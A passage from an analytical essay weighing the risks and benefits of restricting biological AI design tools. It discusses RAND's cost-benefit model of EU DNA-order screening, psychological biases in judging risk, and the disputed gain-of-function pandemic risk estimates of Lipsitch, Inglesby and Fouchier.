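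Clancy's finding that science is worth its risks is therefore compatible with restricting a few tools. A pause in all science fails the test because it would remove the same share of the benefits as of the risk. A filter that hinders a few hundred virologists may pass, even on the superforecasters' figure, but a rule that slows every biologist who designs proteins probably would not.

The weak point is whether anyone can separate the dangerous part from the rest. Clancy quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate, and that attempts to keep military science secret had succeeded for "perhaps half a decade" at most. Clancy replies that several years could be valuable if powerful AI arrives soon. The formula gives the accuracy a restriction needs, but nobody has measured a or b for a design tool, so it is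 unknown whether any restriction is that accurate.

### RAND's model of DNA screening

RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) compares compulsory screening of DNA orders with voluntary guidance and with a rule that applies only to research with EU funding. Some companies already screen voluntarily. EU law does not yet require screening, but the proposed European Biotech Act would.

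The model has more than 200 uncertain inputs, such as market growth and the number of attackers who would try to get around the rule. For each simulation, a spreadsheet draws one value for every input and calculates the expected costs and benefits. RAND ran 1,000 simulations over a ten-year period and discounted later years at 4%.

RAND counts the costs of administration, enforcement, the companies' screening work and lost research. It expects mandatory screening to reduce orders in the EU by 0.6%, because some researchers would be put off, pay more or move their work abroad. A further 0.01% to 0.11% of orders would be wrongly rejected. Each lost order costs the EU €1,000 on average (range €100 to €3,100). That figure is low because researchers have other options, such as making the DNA themselves, and few would abandon the work.

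On the benefit side, RAND starts with a 1% chance in 2027 of a human-caused pandemic about as harmful as COVID-19, which would cost the EU between €12 trillion and €28 trillion. It attributes roughly half of this risk to accidents and half to attacks. Screening would prevent nearly all accidents at laboratories that are not approved to handle dangerous pathogens, and none at those that are. Some attackers would not know about the rule, and others would try several times to avoid it. RAND estimates that mandatory screening would stop 35% of attacks (range 23% to 49%) and that most of the rest would succeed by using suppliers abroad. The rule tied to EU funding would stop 6%, and voluntary guidance 1%.

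The table gives the central results for mandatory screening in billions of euros a year. RAND rounds its figures, so the columns do not match exactly.

| | 2027 | 2031 | 2036 | Ten-year average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 2.9 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Costs | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| Net benefit | 2.5 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |

RAND's summary gives €4.6 billion as the annual average, but in the detailed results that is the figure for 2036, when the market is largest. The average is €3.5 billion. The summary also gives 2036 figures as averages for the other two policies. The rule tied to EU funding has an average net benefit of €0.78 billion, not €1.1 billion, and voluntary guidance has €0.14 billion, not €0.19 billion. The order of the three policies stays the same.

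About 7% of the simulations gave a negative result, mostly when the spreadsheet drew a low probability for the pandemic. The 7% measures how often the policy's expected costs exceed its expected benefits when the inputs vary within the ranges that RAND chose. It is not the share of years in which screening would lose money, because in nearly every year screening would cost money and prevent nothing. Its value comes from a rare year in which it stops a disaster.

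Those ranges came partly from RAND's interviews with three DNA companies, one university user and one screening expert about how the rule would work in practice. RAND warns that these interviewees do not represent the sector. A gift from Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects, paid for part of the work.

### The British model behind it

RAND adapted its model from one of screening in Britain, which Fady, Heron and colleagues built in 2025 for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. *Competitive Compliance*, a 2026 report by Franz, Hovde and Weathers for the American Enterprise Institute, cites a "UK-focused analysis", apparently the same one, which found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. Franz, Hovde and Weathers expect broadly similar results in the United States. RAND's ratio for mandatory screening is about €6 for every €1.

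The two results support each other less than they seem to, because the second model takes its structure from the first. RAND also takes its value for biological research, 50 to 300 times what the research costs, from an earlier version of Clancy's model, and assigns the EU a share of that value in proportion to its economy. If Clancy has overvalued science, RAND has overstated the value of the research that screening would prevent.

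### Which pandemic the forecasters had in mind

RAND's answer depends more on the probability of the pandemic than on almost any other uncertain input. RAND based this probability on the 2025 survey by Williams and colleagues. It read the survey as giving a 1.5% yearly chance, at current AI capabilities, of an event with "roughly the harm of the COVID-19 pandemic", then lowered the figure to 1%.

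The survey asked a slightly different question, with a threshold of 100,000 deaths, roughly 150 times lower than COVID-19's toll in its first two years. The 1.5% also applied only if an LLM matched expert virologists. RAND can defend using it because a model had already done so, but the difference in event size is harder to defend.

An epidemic that passes the threshold could kill far more than 100,000 people, so the average size should be compared with COVID-19. Using the five illustrative epidemic sizes from earlier, which range from 100,000 to a billion deaths, the average epidemic kills about 450,000 people, or 3% of the COVID-19 toll, if each size is ten times rarer than the one below it. RAND's 1% is then equivalent to a 0.03% chance of another COVID-19. If each size is only three times rarer, the average is about 12 million deaths and RAND's reading is nearly right. The forecasters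 in the 2022 tournament expected large epidemics to be relatively common, which supports RAND, but the 2025 panel was not asked about the average.

From its own tests, RAND calculates that mandatory screening would stop being worthwhile in 2036 if the starting probability were below 0.06%. The thin-tailed reading puts the probability below that threshold, and the fat-tailed reading puts it far above. RAND also finds that the policy would fail if the pandemics it prevented cost less than €1 trillion, if fewer than 20% of orders complied, or if more than 11% of research stopped or left the EU.

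Two of these thresholds seem generous given RAND's published totals. Nearly all the benefits are proportional to the probability of the pandemic, and in 2036 they are about five and a half times the costs, so they would equal the costs at a probability of about 0.15%, not RAND's 0.06%. The same method puts the break-even for lost research at 6% or 7%, not 11%. RAND offers to share its spreadsheet, which may explain the difference.

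RAND's central estimates are far from even the stricter thresholds, but not every recent forecast is. The experts and forecasters surveyed in 2026 put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.2% after they learned how novices had performed in the laboratory. If RAND had started from 0.2% and still assumed an outbreak as harmful as COVID-19, the benefits in 2036 would be about €1.3 billion and the costs about €1 billion.

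### Research that RAND does not count

RAND's figure for lost research covers projects that the rule delays, changes or drives abroad in the near term. RAND discusses the longer-term effects on Europe's capacity to innovate but does not fully quantify them. Clancy's model is about these longer-term effects, since most of the value he finds in science comes from gains that build up over many decades.

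The omission would have to be large to change the result. Averaged over ten years, lost research costs €310 million a year and the net benefit is €3.5 billion a year. The average loss from an abandoned order would have to rise from €1,000 to about €12,000, roughly four times the top of RAND's range, before mandatory screening did more harm than good. This calculation is illustrative and assumes RAND's 1% probability. At 0.2%, even a small increase in research losses would eliminate the net benefit.

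The estimate that only 0.6% of orders would be lost is plausible for screening. RAND expects the rule to raise the cost of research by at most 0.2%, because DNA is usually less than 1% of a research budget. The American limits on stem-cell funding cut output by far more than 11%, but they withheld money, whereas screening mostly adds checks. The effect of restricting a design tool would be somewhere between the two. A restriction could leave a typical biologist unaffected but deprive a virologist of the best method for an entire project.

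### Using RAND's figures for a design tool

RAND's model is useful for estimating e, the share of the danger that a restriction removes, because it accounts for attackers who look for another supplier. Its figure of 35% of attacks stopped covers only attacks that would begin in the EU with an order for DNA. A 1% chance of a pandemic that costs the EU €20 trillion is an expected loss of €200 billion a year. The €2.9 billion of benefits in 2027 is about 1.5% of that, so the inequality should use 1.5% for e, not 35%, when the probability is 1%.

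Only part of that 1.5% would apply to a design tool. Nearly half of the benefits RAND estimates come from preventing accidents, mainly at laboratories that order something dangerous by mistake. Restricting design software would probably do little about those, so the relevant benefits are the ones from preventing attacks. Based on RAND's averages across all three policies, stopping one percentage point of attacks is worth about €60 million to €75 million a year to the EU.

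That range can be used to estimate roughly how much research the EU could lose to a tool restriction before the restriction did more harm than good. If the restriction stopped 1% of those attacks, the limit would be about 65,000 orders' worth of research a year, at RAND's €1,000 each. With a pandemic probability of 0.2% instead of 1%, the limit falls to about 13,000. It would fall further if screening were already mandatory, because some of the attackers the restriction stopped would have failed to get their DNA anyway.

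## Why unseen losses and dreaded disasters are both misjudged

Clancy and RAND each put a probability and a value on both the benefits and the risks. Few people who decide about a tool do that. Company reviewers, journal editors and legislators are more likely to form an impression of how bad each outcome would be, and psychologists have found several errors in such impressions. Some make people too willing to restrict a technology, and others make them too relaxed about it. The main experiments did not concern biological design tools, so applying them here takes some argument.

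### Losses that nobody sees

In 1850 the French economist Frédéric Bastiat told the story of a shopkeeper who pays six francs to replace a broken window. Onlookers console him by saying that broken windows keep glaziers in work. They see the six francs the glazier earns, but not the shoes the shopkeeper would have bought instead. Bastiat thought people judge policies the same way, by their visible effects, and forget what would have happened otherwise.

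Critics of drug regulators say they give too little weight to patients who die while a good drug waits for approval, whom the economist Alex Tabarrok calls the "invisible graveyard". If the FDA approves a harmful drug, doctors can trace injuries to it and Congress asks who approved it, but patients who die because a good drug was delayed die of the disease they already had. An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore ask for too much evidence. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, complained that he could find no congressional investigation of a failure to approve a drug, but too many hearings criticising approvals to count.

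The argument is about incentives, so it would hold even if officials made no errors of judgement. But it implies that they are too cautious in every case, whereas Montazerhodjat and Lo found the usual standard far too strict for pancreatic cancer and slightly too lenient for prostate cancer. Drug companies have also paid fees for faster reviews under the 1992 act, and a company with a drug in the queue knows roughly what the delay costs it. A laboratory that loses a design tool can complain about the inconvenience, but it can't identify the medicine it would have found.

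Companies face the same imbalance. Ritov and Baron (1990) note in *Reluctance to vaccinate* that American law held manufacturers liable for injuries from vaccines they sold, but not for vaccines they decided not to make. In 1987 the only American maker of the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough set aside 70% of the vaccine's price for lawsuits. The vaccine caused a serious permanent injury about once in 310,000 doses, far less harm than whooping cough alone had once done to infants. An AI company could likewise face hearings over an answer that helped an attacker, whereas a refusal usually does no more than annoy a customer. University developers have the opposite incentive, because their careers depend on publishing work that other people use.

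A related claim is that people care more about an identified victim than about statistics. In a 2007 experiment by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, people who read about one named hungry girl gave an average of $2.38 to charity, while those who read figures about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. The effect may be much weaker than that. Maier, Wong and Feldman found no difference when they repeated the experiment in 2023 with about 1,000 people and hypothetical donations, and an earlier meta-analysis of 41 studies found a very small average effect.

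It is also unclear whether sympathy for identifiable victims favours restriction, since the victims of a future epidemic are as anonymous today as the patients waiting for a cure. After an attack, investigators might trace it to a tool, but nobody could trace a death to the lack of one. Patients sometimes do know that they are waiting. In 1988 AIDS activists demonstrated outside the FDA's headquarters for quicker access to experimental drugs, and the agency later loosened its rules. But nobody can organise the patients who would benefit from a protein that no one has designed yet.

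### Dread and small probabilities

*How safe is safe enough* (Fischhoff et al., 1978) reported a survey of 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, and their husbands. The participants judged 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power, and generally thought the current risks too high. Their ratings fell along two dimensions. Dread risks kill many people at once, are likely to be fatal and cause gut-level fear. Unknown risks are new, have delayed effects and are poorly understood by scientists or the people exposed to them. *Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) reported that the more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

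An engineered pandemic would presumably score near the top for dread, because it could kill millions of people who hadn't chosen the risk and couldn't control it. A delayed medicine wouldn't appear on a list of hazards rated for dread.

In *What makes risk acceptable*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the survey with 75 Americans recruited online. The 30 items ranked in a similar order of perceived risk to 1978, with a correlation of 0.83 between the two rankings. Dread explained 37% of the variation in the ratings, up from 21%.

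Contrary to the usual claim, items that scored higher on the unknown dimension seemed less risky, and this effect was about as large as the opposite effect of dread. One reason may be that the list dates from the 1970s, so few of its items are new. When Fox-Glassman and Weber separated out the nine characteristics behind the two dimensions, newness did go with higher perceived risk. But with nine overlapping characteristics and only 30 items, that result could easily change.

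Judging something risky also didn't mean wanting more protection from it. In 1978 the two were closely correlated, but in the replication the correlation was too weak to distinguish from chance. Handguns had the highest perceived risk, yet on average people considered that level acceptable. The replication used a small online sample that leaned Democratic, but its results are still a reason not to assume that public dread turns directly into support for a rule.

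Where dread does shape policy, it can cause large harms that are hard to see. Reason's *Fear Itself* argues that the halt in building American nuclear plants led utilities to build coal plants instead, which caused many more health problems than the reactors probably would have. Reason is a libertarian magazine that generally opposes regulation, but coal smoke kills far more people in an ordinary year than nuclear power does.

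Strong feelings also make people less sensitive to probability. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, cites reactions to abandoned waste dumps and the 2001 anthrax letters, along with experiments. In one of these experiments, described in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, Rottenstreich and Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid either a painful but harmless electric shock or the loss of $20. The table gives the median answers.

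| Outcome to avoid | At a 1% chance | At a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Painful electric shock | $7 | $10 |

When the probability rose 99-fold, the price rose 18-fold for the money but less than 1.5-fold for the shock. The hypothetical restriction, which removes a tenth of the risk, was worthwhile when the yearly chance of catastrophe was 1 in 1,000 and harmful when it was 1 in 10,000. Someone who thinks about epidemics as these people thought about shocks would support the restriction almost equally in both cases.

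Vivid description has a similar effect. Reason reports that law students would pay about $60 on average to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of cancer, and $210 if they had first read how gruesome cancer can be. Even the lower figure implies $60 million for each death avoided, several times the roughly $10 million or more that American agencies use. The answer options jumped from $0 to $25, which probably contributed to the high amounts, so the gap between the two groups is better evidence than either figure.

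### Causing harm and allowing it

People often judge a harm they cause more severely than an equal harm they fail to prevent, a tendency called omission bias. Ritov and Baron told 53 students about a disease that kills 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent it completely, but its side effects would kill some children, not necessarily the same ones. Each student gave the highest death rate from side effects at which they thought the government should still make the vaccine compulsory. Any rate below 10 in 10,000 would save lives overall, but only 9% of the students would accept a rate as high as 9, and 23% would accept no deaths at all.

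A smaller second experiment varied what the students knew. The students stated how many deaths per 10,000 vaccinated children they would accept before refusing the vaccine for their own child.

| What the students knew | Average limit |
|---|---|
| Side effects kill some children | 5.5 |
| Only 100 in 10,000 children are vulnerable to the side effects, and no test can show which | 4.4 |
| As above, and a chemical in the body makes them vulnerable | 3.2 |
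| The vaccine is harmless but sometimes fails, and children then die of the disease | 7.1 |

The second and third rows describe the same danger as the first. Ritov and Baron stated that the overall death rate was unchanged and only drew attention to a fact that nobody could find out. When they instead mentioned an unidentifiable group vulnerable to the disease, it made no consistent difference. Missing information counted against acting but not against doing nothing. This matters for biological tools because nobody can safely test the worst dangers in full, so an opponent of release can always name something unknown.

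In 2013 scientists reported a new form of botulinum toxin that available antidotes seemed unable to neutralise, and *The Journal of Infectious Diseases* published their paper without the genetic sequence. Imperiale and Casadevall (2018), in *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, recount that later work showed existing antidotes did neutralise the toxin. Withholding the sequence had stopped other laboratories from checking the claim or starting work on countermeasures. The editors' caution was still reasonable given what they knew, and a decision isn't biased merely because the danger turned out to be smaller than expected.

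The size of omission bias is disputed. Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*, questioned whether the vaccine studies demonstrate it at all. Critics have objected that balancing tiny death rates is an unnatural task and that a simple choice of whether to vaccinate would be a better test. But some parents do seem to show the bias with a real vaccine. In *Omission bias and pertussis vaccination* (1994), a survey with 103 respondents, parents who refused the whooping-cough vaccine were more likely to show the bias, even after accounting for how dangerous they thought the vaccine was.

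Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated a classic experiment that didn't involve vaccines, with 313 people. In one story, a tennis player wants his rival to eat a dressing that will make him ill. Some participants read that he recommended it, and others read that he said nothing while the rival ordered it. Those who read about the recommendation judged him more immoral by a little under half a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call a moderate effect. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2021), a meta-analysis of 13 articles, found almost the same average effect, but it was weaker for decisions than for blame, and there were some signs that journals had favoured positive results.

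How omission bias affects decisions on design tools depends on which option counts as the action. For a developer with an unpublished model, release is the action, so the bias favours holding it back. For a legislator, the action is passing a restriction. About 97% of biological AI models have no documented safeguard, so the bias favours leaving them open. Ritov and Baron also mention earlier work in which people preferred action when the decision-maker held a position of responsibility.

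The bias should be weaker for AI tools than for vaccines. Jamison and colleagues found that people blamed an actor more when they saw a closer causal link between the action and the harm, and a clearer intention. A developer who publishes a model doesn't intend an attack, and someone else has to carry it out.

### Why people can also be too calm

Nobody alive has experienced an engineered pandemic. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) tested how people treat rare events they know only from experience. Half the participants read the odds of two gambles, and the other half learned them by drawing cards from two decks as often as they liked. One choice was between losing 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who drew cards. The card-drawers typically drew about seven cards from each deck, and with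 seven draws there is a 48% chance of never seeing the large loss. A 2018 meta-analysis by Wulff and colleagues confirmed that people choose differently when they learn the odds by sampling, but the average difference was only about ten percentage points.

This could lead people with the same information to disagree. A biologist who has used open tools for years and never seen a disaster will tend to give the rare event too little weight, while a security analyst who has mostly read descriptions of disasters will tend to give it too much.

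Imperiale and Casadevall describe such a change among scientists. After the anthrax letters, the main worry was a deliberate attack. As years passed without another, and investigators traced the letters to an insider at a government laboratory, the threat appeared to recede and people outside the security community worried more about accidents. Some of that was a sensible response to evidence, but years without an attack provide very little evidence about the chance of a rare event. For example, 25 years would pass without a catastrophe 78% of the time if the yearly chance were 1 in 100, and 98% of the time if it were 1 in 1,000. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely should, after those 25 years, still give the higher one a 44% chance.

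Insurance decisions follow a similar pattern. In some experiments reviewed in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1985), people insured more readily against a likely small loss than against an unlikely large one, even when the premiums were equally fair.

People are also poor at judging how much worse a larger disaster is. In a 1997 study, Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked people about a water programme that would save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp. They valued it more highly when the camp held 11,000 people than when it held 250,000. In another study, people were willing to pay about $80 to save 2,000 birds from oil ponds, and only $88 to save 200,000.

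Suppose an epidemic ten times larger feels only twice as bad. One that kills 10 million people then feels four times as bad as one that kills 100,000, instead of a hundred times as bad. Since the largest epidemics may account for most of the expected harm, this error could lead people to overlook most of the case for a restriction. They would also underestimate the diffuse losses from delay, but by less, because those losses involve smaller numbers.

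Developers have their own reasons for optimism. Weinstein found in 1980 that students rated good events as more likely to happen to them than to their classmates, and bad events as less likely, which cannot be true of most of them. People who build a tool also gain reputation, grants or income when others use it. In 2024 more than 170 scientists who work on protein design signed a statement that the benefits of current AI in their field far outweigh the potential harm. Most of them had a stake in that conclusion, though they also knew the tools better than almost anyone. In the same statement they accepted a restriction on themselves by committing to buy DNA only from companies that screen orders.

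Liking a technology can also affect how people judge its dangers. Across many technologies, risk and benefit often go together, since society has little reason to tolerate something that is both dangerous and useless. Yet Alhakami and Slovic (1994) found that people tend to judge the things they like to be both safer and more useful. Finucane and colleagues (2000) found that when people read that nuclear power had large benefits, they rated its risks lower, though they had learned nothing about the risks. This tendency to see useful technologies as safer also grew stronger when people had to answer quickly. Efendić and colleagues repeated the information experiment on a larger scale in 2021 and got broadly the same result, except that reading about small benefits didn't make a technology seem riskier.

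Neither the 1978 survey nor its repeat found a clear relationship between perceived risk and benefit. This doesn't contradict Finucane's finding, because in both surveys one group judged the risks and another judged the benefits. When the same person judges both, liking the technology can make its risks seem lower and its benefits seem higher.

This habit affects both supporters and skeptics. A biologist who admires protein design may assume that its dangers are small, and someone who distrusts AI may assume that its medical benefits are exaggerated. Such a person shifts both sides of the inequality at once, so the answer looks much more certain than the evidence for either side justifies.

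### What the public and biologists think

In an April 2025 Pew Research Center report on AI in general, 56% of the AI experts surveyed expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of American adults. That fits the idea that people who like a technology see fewer dangers in it. But 58% of the public and 56% of the experts worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. The experts' optimism had not made them oppose regulation, much as the people who feared handguns in the 2013 survey had not asked for less risk.

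These questions did not separate biological tools from chatbots, self-driving cars or anything else. Few members of the public can have a settled view of biological design tools, and their answers would probably depend on whether a survey mentioned cures or pandemics first.

Biologists' views are just as hard to establish, and biologists disagree with one another. Imperiale and Casadevall, both microbiologists who served for nine years on the American government's biosecurity advisory board, believe that research on dangerous pathogens is essential and the question is how to do it safely. They also cite surveys suggesting that young scientists may avoid such work because of the controversy. Some virologists have argued that the riskiest experiments are unjustifiable. The best measure of biologists' judgement is probably the forecast of how many novices with chatbots would complete the laboratory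 tasks. The virologists overestimated the novices' success by more than any other group, whereas a bias towards their own field would predict an underestimate.

### What a charge of bias can settle

Each side can use this research to explain away the other's position. Supporters of openness can attribute calls for restriction to dread, and supporters of restriction can attribute the resistance to optimism and years without a disaster. Neither explanation shows that the other side is wrong. Even if someone fears engineered pandemics only because of a film, the yearly probability of one could still be 1 in 100.

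Dread in particular responds to features of a risk that ought to matter. The potential to kill many people at once, and the likelihood that victims die, are part of H, the size of the harm. Lack of control matters because nobody can recall a virus that spreads, or a model whose weights are public. Involuntary exposure has no place in an expected-value sum, but many people think it wrong to impose a risk on those who have not agreed to it. In a 1987 article, Slovic defended the public on such grounds, arguing that laypeople have a richer view of risk than experts who count only deaths. According to a National Academies guide to these disputes, the distinction between "actual" and "perceived" risk is misconceived, and laypeople and experts are solving different problems.

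The gut feeling left after allowing for these features is harder to defend as a guide to policy. An analyst who has already put a very large H into the inequality shouldn't add a further margin because the event is frightening, since it is frightening mostly for its size, which H already includes.

Omission bias raises a different difficulty because some moral philosophers think that causing a death really is worse than allowing one. Ritov and Baron reply that if you must either kill five people or let ten die, all drawn at random from the same population, everyone in that population would prefer you to act, since acting halves their risk. This reply holds only if the same people face both risks. Patients who need a new cancer drug are mostly old, whereas a pandemic could kill people of any age, so a restriction moves risk from some people to others. Some students in Ritov and Baron's study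 objected for this reason. When the vaccine would kill only children whom the disease would have killed anyway, 47% accepted the highest risk, compared with 9% before.

The experiments are also a poor guide to the size of the error in real decisions. Most participants were students or online volunteers who answered hypothetical questions for a few dollars. Expert panels work for much longer on one question and can check one another, though the virologists' forecast shows that this doesn't always prevent errors.

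Evidence of bias is most useful for deciding how much to trust an opinion given without reasons. If a developer says only that a tool is safe, the listener should allow for the developer's stake in it. The same applies when a biosecurity organisation says only that the tool is dangerous, since its funding depends partly on concern about such dangers. Once either explains how it reached a probability, a critic has to find the mistake in the estimate, and pointing to motives no longer helps.

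## Why neither side has rigorous numbers

Two groups of scientists have published full calculations of the risk from gain-of-function research. They started from the same accident reports, but their estimates differ by a factor of about 40 million. These calculations are the best-documented attempt to quantify a biological risk of this kind, and most of the difficulties they faced also apply to design tools.

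### Two estimates for one kind of laboratory

The dispute was about the bird flu experiments on ferrets. Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, led one of them. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, and Thomas Inglesby, a specialist in health security, feared that an accident in a laboratory doing this work could start a pandemic.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated the expected deaths from such research by multiplying three numbers. The first was the chance that someone in the laboratory catches the virus. American laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, had reported four infections over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% a year for each laboratory. The second was the chance that such an infection spreads widely, which ranged from 5% to 60% across various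 models. Multiplying these gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance per year that one laboratory starts a pandemic. The third was the pandemic's death toll. They assumed that 24% to 38% of the world would catch the virus, as in past flu pandemics, and that 1% to 60% of those people would die. The result was 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths for each year that one laboratory did the work.

Lipsitch and Inglesby called the calculation illustrative and listed reasons why it might be too high or too low. They also mistakenly put the mildest pandemic at 2 million deaths. Their inputs give about 17 million, the figure that fits their lower total of 2,000.

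In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (January 2015), Fouchier pointed out that none of the infections in the accident reports involved a virus. He therefore started from a rate below one infection in 70,000 person-years and lowered it for each precaution in his own laboratory, where ten people had access. The table shows how the two estimates diverged. The first factor is an illustrative calculation from both letters, and the others are Fouchier's own.

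| Step in Fouchier's estimate | Lowers the risk by a factor of about |
|---|---|
| Counting only viral infections, and ten people instead of an average laboratory's 34 | 14 |
| Airtight cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 |
| Vaccinating the staff | 3 |
| Giving antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 |
| Less virus shed by staff who are vaccinated and treated | 100 |
| Quarantine after any exposure | 100 |
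| A virus adapted to ferrets spreads less well in people | 2 |

Fouchier concluded that an infection would spread beyond the laboratory's staff less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's equivalent figure is once in 1,000 to 10,000 years.

Three round numbers, a 10 and two 100s, account for a factor of 100,000 in Fouchier's estimate. He wrote that nobody had measured how well each safety measure works, and he assumed that they cut infections at least tenfold. For quarantine, he reasoned that an exposed worker would meet at most one person instead of about 100. Without those three numbers, his estimate would be one escape in roughly 330,000 years.

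In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) called the factor of 10 arbitrary and argued that Fouchier had counted some protection twice, because many workers in the accident reports had already received vaccines and prompt treatment. From clinical studies, they estimated that drugs and vaccines make an infected person 5 to 8 times less infectious, not 100 times.

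Lipsitch and Inglesby also objected to how Fouchier treated the absence of viral infections. Statisticians have a rule of thumb that if an event has not happened in n years of observation, its true yearly rate could still be as high as 3/n. For 2,044 laboratory-years, that limit is about 0.15%, close to the 0.2% that Lipsitch and Inglesby had started with, so the record that Fouchier found reassuring hardly conflicts with their estimate.

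Another weakness of Fouchier's method is that multiplying the factors assumes the safeguards fail independently, but an infection that nobody notices gets past both the drugs and the quarantine. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed, those two measures can't cut the risk by more than a factor of ten, whereas Fouchier credits them with a factor of 500. Staff can also take a pathogen out of containment by mistake. Lipsitch and Inglesby cite three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in which workers wrongly believed that the material they were moving was safe.

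The factor in the last row of the table affects the benefits as well as the risk. The ferret experiments were supposed to show which bird flu viruses might threaten people. Lipsitch and Inglesby give an example in which only a quarter of the viruses produced this way would be dangerous to humans. The risk is then a quarter of what it would be if all of them were dangerous, but health officials who use the results as a warning system respond to a strain that is harmless to people three times out of four. Likewise, if a design tool's designs seldom work in the laboratory, both its danger and its medical value are lower.

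Lipsitch and Inglesby make the stronger case about infection rates, though their upper death toll depends on a fatality rate that may be far too high for a virus that spreads easily. Fouchier's final figure is too small to believe, regardless of the merits of each step, because the chance that he made a serious mistake is much larger than one in 33 billion. If there is a 1% chance that the lowest estimate from Lipsitch and Inglesby is right, the average risk is at least one pandemic in a million years.

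### A risk in numbers and a benefit in words

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, $1.1 million for an independent risk-benefit analysis of gain-of-function research (CIDRAP, *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*). The firm interviewed 86 people with a stake in the research, from graduate students to officials (Meyer and Casagrande, 2016, *Additional Interview Data*).

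For *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016), a team simulated the chains of events by which a pathogen could escape by accident, such as through spills, bites and needle injuries. Most of these chains begin with a human mistake. Casagrande reported that, apart from records of animal bites, the team found hardly any data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes and had to borrow error rates from other industries. He concluded that a rigorous estimate of the absolute risk was impossible.

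The team therefore compared modified viruses with natural ones. An unknown error rate affects both, so most of its effect cancels when an analyst divides one risk by the other. In one of Casagrande's examples, a change to a seasonal flu strain makes an outbreak two to three times as likely to escape local control and ten times as deadly worldwide, so the risk is 20 to 30 times as high. But nobody can tell from a ratio whether an experiment is worth doing. Thirty times a tiny risk may be acceptable, and Casagrande noted that officials had never agreed on how much risk was acceptable even for natural viruses. He thought much of the wider dispute came from that disagreement.

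An absolute figure still required the probability of the first infection. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *An Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific RA* (2016) complained that Gryphon "basically guesses" at this step.

Gryphon gave no probabilities for the benefits. In *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, Casagrande, Meyer and Berger (2015) told the government's biosecurity advisers that they would instead describe the barriers to each benefit. For example, pandemic flu vaccines take at least six months to arrive, and some of the experiments could help manufacturers grow vaccine virus faster. One barrier was that regulators might have to license the modified virus. Other methods, such as adding ingredients that make smaller doses effective, could also relieve vaccine shortages.

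Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, explain why the assessments of risk and benefit came out so differently. A laboratory accident has to pass through known steps to become a pandemic, and analysts can estimate the likelihood of each, even if poorly, but nobody can list the possible results of research that hasn't happened yet. Ronald Atlas, a microbiologist quoted in the National Academies' *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015), called it impossible to quantify the benefits of fundamental research for a risk-benefit assessment.

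That is too strong for a benefit as specific as a faster vaccine. An analyst could ask how likely it is that the experiment produces a better strain, that regulators license it, that manufacturers adopt it, and that no other method gets there first. The answers would be poor. If one expert puts each of the four steps at 50% and another puts each at 10%, their estimates of the overall probability differ 625-fold. But the published risk estimates differed by far more. Farquhar and colleagues prefer explicit guesses about risk to hidden ones because other people can argue with an explicit guess, and the same reasoning applies to benefits.

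### What is missing on the benefit side

Measuring how much research a restriction prevents requires a comparison with what would have happened without it. The stem-cell limits allowed something close to that comparison, because they applied in a single country and left a similar field unrestricted. If a developer restricts a design tool everywhere on the same day, there is no unrestricted group to compare with. Researchers could still compare fields that use the tool heavily with fields that don't, but those fields probably differed before the restriction.

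It is also hard to say how much of a discovery to credit to one tool. A team might predict a protein's shape with one program, design a binder with another and rely throughout on public databases. If the project needed every one of them, an analyst could credit each with the drug's full value, and the total would be several times what the drug is worth. If each program has a good substitute, removing any one would do little harm, but removing them all would do a great deal. An analyst who studies restrictions one at a time can therefore find each one harmless and miss the damage they do together.

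Lipsitch and Inglesby also argue that scientists who can't do one experiment do another, so the loss is only the difference in benefit between the two. They add that the hope of unexpected discoveries is a reason to fund science in general, not to prefer one risky line of work. Their argument is stronger for laboratory experiments than for free software, because cancelling an experiment frees money for other research and losing access to free software doesn't.

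Benefits also come late. Clancy assumed that a discovery takes 74 years to reach the average person. Farquhar and colleagues describe a much quicker case, the 2005 reconstruction of the virus behind the 1918 flu pandemic. Critics said at the time that its promised benefits were vague, but the work plausibly helped manage the 2009 pandemic. That claim comes from the scientists who did the work, so even a success is hard to confirm independently.

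Projects that nobody starts are the losses that leave the least evidence. A student who hears that a tool is difficult to get may choose another subject without applying, so she would not appear in any record of refusals. Furman and colleagues could detect missing stem-cell papers only because they knew how many to expect, which nobody knows for a tool released last month.

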